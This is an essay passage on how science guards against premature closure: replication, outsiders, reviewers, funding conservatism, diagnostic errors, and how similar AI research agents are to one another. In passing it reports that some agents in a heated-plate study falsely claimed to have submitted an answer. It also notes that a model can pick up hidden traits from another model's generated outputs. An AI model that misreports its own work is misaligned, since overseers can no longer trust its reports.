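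It matters who repeats a finding. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with a separate set of large-scale experiments. Claims from centralized communities, where the same people take part in much of the work, were less likely to agree with the experiments. Published findings that supported a claim outnumbered those that opposed it by about 14 to 1, so someone reading the literature would have had little warning that a claim might be wrong.

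A successful replication is weaker evidence that a theory is complete. Repeating the measurements of the leveling-off curve between x = 1 and x = 10 would confirm the straight line every time. A replication is more informative when it changes something the theory treats as irrelevant. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* discusses mouse experiments in which a gene's effect depends on the laboratory. Such a disagreement can mean that one laboratory made a mistake or that the theory should include something about the surroundings. One replication rarely shows which. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that dozens of replications produced "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings".

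An AI system can easily rerun an analysis a thousand times, which will catch coding errors and lucky random numbers but not an error in the data set, simulator or language model that every run shares. Agreement between different methods can also mislead, as it did for the speed of light. A real replication of a robotic laboratory's work would need other machines, other suppliers and preferably a different model to interpret the results. It is also unclear how good agents are at the simpler task of reproducing published results, because the evidence from two similar benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, is contradictory.

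### Outsiders and turnover

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared the small subfields where these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

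After a star scientist's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The outsiders' contribution kept growing and made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The increase came from influential papers.

| Rank of outsiders' papers by later citations | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
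| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The newcomers worked on central questions in the subfield but drew on different literature. The growth came entirely from papers that cited nothing from the subfield itself.

The prospect of challenging a star scientist was apparently enough to keep outsiders away, and stars did not seem to rely on controlling money or journals. After a star died, close collaborators could still discourage newcomers, especially in tightly knit fields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the findings to fields organized differently, such as particle physics. Citations also measure a paper's influence, not whether it is correct. Still, because the study compares similar subfields, it is unusually good evidence that established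 leaders delay useful work.

New AI models replace old ones within months, but a successor trained on the same literature brings little outside perspective. Developers also often train new models on the output of older ones, which can pass on hidden traits. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model picked up a systematic tendency of another only from number sequences the other had generated.

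Designers can make an agent an outsider more directly by hiding information it would recognize. Zhang and Li did this by replacing gene names with codes, and their agents then followed the evidence far more often. But the codes also kept agents from using what they knew about the genes, so a system might show the names to one agent, hide them from another, and investigate where the two disagree. Starting again with an empty record may also help, since Ríos-García and colleagues' agents did very badly when they were given the late steps of a failed attempt.

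### Reviewers and deliberate critics

In peer review, people with no stake in a paper are supposed to find its weaknesses. Two experiments suggest that reviewers are harder on unfamiliar conclusions. In 1977 Michael Mahoney found that referees rated a manuscript's methods higher when it agreed with their presumed theoretical views. In 2000 Karl Resch and colleagues found that reviewers of fictitious medical studies rated conventional treatments above unorthodox ones even when the evidence was equally strong. Such review could make a field slower to find what its theory lacks, even while removing bad work.

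Automated critics such as CriticAL have done well at checking a stated theory against data, but judging ideas without new data is harder. Bisht and colleagues argue that a critic without new data only reorders ideas the underlying model has already produced. Tang and Yang's results fit this, because the agent designs with reviewers and tournaments still produced narrower ideas than people did.

The argument is strongest for ideas the model can't produce at all, because no amount of reviewing will find them. Sampling widely and criticizing carefully can find a rare idea, provided the critic recognizes it. If a model produces the right idea on average once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect critic has a 1% chance of finding it in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

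Agents could also debate each other, but *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) notes that debates designed to end in consensus often reach it too early and can spread invented facts. Agreement is the wrong goal for a critic that is meant to find omissions.

### Has human science become more conservative?

Human scientific institutions may be a poor model to copy. Godfrey-Smith and Forber answered Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives by noting that scientific communities are now larger and better connected than in Darwin's day. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that three historical changes have made those communities worse at developing fundamentally new theories.

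Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with their own money or a patron's. Darwin's colleagues might ridicule him, but they couldn't take away his income. Professional scientists, by contrast, depended on their colleagues' opinion of their work. After the Second World War, governments began paying for specific projects that panels of experts had approved in advance, so a scientist had to convince people trained in the current theory before starting. More recently, large projects have employed many junior researchers on a senior scientist's program, so a senior scientist who takes a risk also risks the junior researchers' careers.

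Stanford supports this with figures from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The median age at which researchers with a PhD first led an NIH-funded project rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of the NIH's competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. In a survey of applicants to the National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed the agency was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research. Stanford acknowledges that disappointed applicants would complain about any system, but some administrators share their view. An acting NIH director said its system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research".

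This is good evidence that scientists propose safer projects than they otherwise would, but weaker evidence that communities miss more theories than they used to, because none of the figures are counts of new theories. A realist can reply that the size of modern fields offsets much of this caution. If only one scientist in 100 is free to be unorthodox, a field of 10,000 still has 100 of them, more than the handful of people who were working on heredity in 1870. Stanford also cites Zollman's simulations as a reason to doubt that better communication helps, but Rosenstock and colleagues have since shown that Zollman's result holds only under narrow conditions. Stanford accepts that today's communities are better at testing and applying theories.

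An automated research system could escape some of these pressures. An agent exploring an odd idea on a computer doesn't need a panel's approval and has no salary to lose. But when it needs a particle accelerator or a clinical trial, somebody has to approve the cost, and they will be as cautious as they are with human scientists.

### Premature closure in medicine

Doctors have studied premature closure more directly than most scientists have. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* reports that 75% of diagnostic errors are errors of thinking, with premature closure among the most common causes. A well-known source for such figures is a 2005 study in which Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Because the study included only errors, it can't show how often stopping early leads to one. It leaves out doctors who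 stopped early and were right. Ruhmkorff found the same problem in Stanford's historical cases.

Attempts to prevent premature closure have had mixed results. In 2010 Sílvia Mamede and colleagues asked trainee doctors to revisit cases and list the findings for and against their first diagnosis, which improved their accuracy. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognize such biases and look further, but their trial, published in 2014, found no reduction in errors. General advice about uncertainty also didn't help Weston and colleagues' agents.

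Language models seem to make much the same errors. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong answers from seven models on difficult stomach and bowel cases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lacked the necessary knowledge in 4.2% of its errors but ignored a key clue in 72.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, lacked the knowledge in none of its errors, but misread a key clue in 54.7% and ignored one in 39.1%. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, recurring errors included choosing a common disease after recognizing signs of a rare one, and overlooking test results that ruled a diagnosis out.

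*Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, a small study of 42 cases, describes a 15-year-old with bone cancer in the thigh who had been injured the day before. The model diagnosed a fracture, which the researchers classed as premature closure encouraged by the mention of an injury. Letting the model look up reference material biased its diagnoses toward malignant disease in some cases.

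These studies show that a model can fail to consider the right diagnosis even when it has the relevant knowledge. They don't show whether a second model or a required list of alternatives would help. Most of the models they report detailed figures for are now old.

### Why many AI researchers may count as few

Safeguards in human science rely on scientists making different mistakes. To measure how much AI models differ from one another, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the full text of about 100 papers and asked for new hypotheses. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity for materials science papers was 0.64 between companies and 0.72 within one model. For biology papers, it was 0.69 and 0.76.

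They also calculated an effective number of hypotheses, which counts near-copies as one. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Some similarity is expected because every answer had to extend the same paper, and these figures include no human comparison. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as human authors'. But if different models share even a modest blind spot, their failure to find a rival theory is much weaker evidence that none exists than it seems.

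One likely cause is the training data. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, points out that the literature leaves out ideas that scientists dropped, projects that nobody funded, and most failures. A model that learns from it to predict what scientists will do next may therefore recommend more research of the kind already published, and its predictions may come true because scientists follow them.

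Training after the initial stage may narrow the range further. Developers adjust a model toward answers that human raters prefer, and Bisht and colleagues cite research showing that this reduces the variety of its output. They argue that raters will tend to prefer ideas that fit their existing beliefs. The results of their experiment fit this explanation, but shared training data could also explain them, since the experiment did not compare models before and after this stage.

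AI tools were associated with narrower research even before agents arrived. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22% lower. Research that used AI also concentrated on topics with plenty of data. UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes these topics as "lonely crowds", where many papers cite the same work but seldom interact.

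The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers and does not mean that science as a whole shrank by that much. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and most of those used older methods, such as programs that classify images. The study is therefore weak evidence about what autonomous agents will do, but it does show that tools can help individual scientists while drawing them toward the same topics.

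Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could lead a whole field to premature closure. If scientists prefer questions that these tools handle well, they may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. Messeri and Crockett call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth". They do not measure whether it is happening, but it would be hard to notice from inside the field.

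### What machines could do better

Keeping a rival theory under consideration takes years of somebody's career in a human community, but only some storage and computing in a machine. The benefit has been fairly clear in simulations, where EvoSCM explained hidden laws better with several causal models than with one. Testing the extra theories in a laboratory, however, is still as expensive as before.

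AI agents also have no reputations to protect, but they still defend conclusions that their own data contradict, as Eulig found with the particle detector. However, a designer can give the same data to a new agent that has never seen the old conclusion, which is difficult to do with human scientists. A fair test would compare how often new and continuing agents drop a wrong theory.

Automated systems have a clearer advantage in recording failures. Laboratories seldom publish experiments that didn't work, but software can save every one automatically. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists. The full AutoScientists team also shared its dead ends, though its advantage over isolated agents may have come from other kinds of sharing. Agents' own summaries are less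 reliable than automatic logs, since some agents in the heated-plate study falsely stated that they had submitted an answer.

Designers can also assign agents to dissent. A human may suffer for arguing against a popular theory, but an agent will do it whenever instructed. Automated critics show that this works for finding flaws in a stated model. There is less evidence that an agent told to disagree will find a serious new theory, and Tang and Yang's results with instructions to be original are discouraging. A more specific assignment may do better. Khosrowi describes a system by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans that uses records of who has worked on what to find "alien" hypotheses, which are promising but unlikely to occur to scientists in the field.

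Several proposals would build such differences into institutions. Stanford recommends spending less of the public budget through project review and more on prizes and on creative people who can choose their own projects, while accepting that more research would fail. Evans, who also worked on the study of 41.3 million papers, wants AI systems "tuned to surprise" that help collect new kinds of data, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems record every hypothesis before testing it. A machine could do this automatically in one step, and the register would preserve failures and show when many systems propose the same hypothesis.

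Researchers could test some of these ideas at little expense by adapting the experiment in which Prystawski and colleagues withheld a known theory from Auto-Psych. They could give several groups of agents the same data and computing budget. One group could assign dissenters, another could hide familiar names, and a third could use models with different training. The researchers could then count how often each group found the withheld theory.
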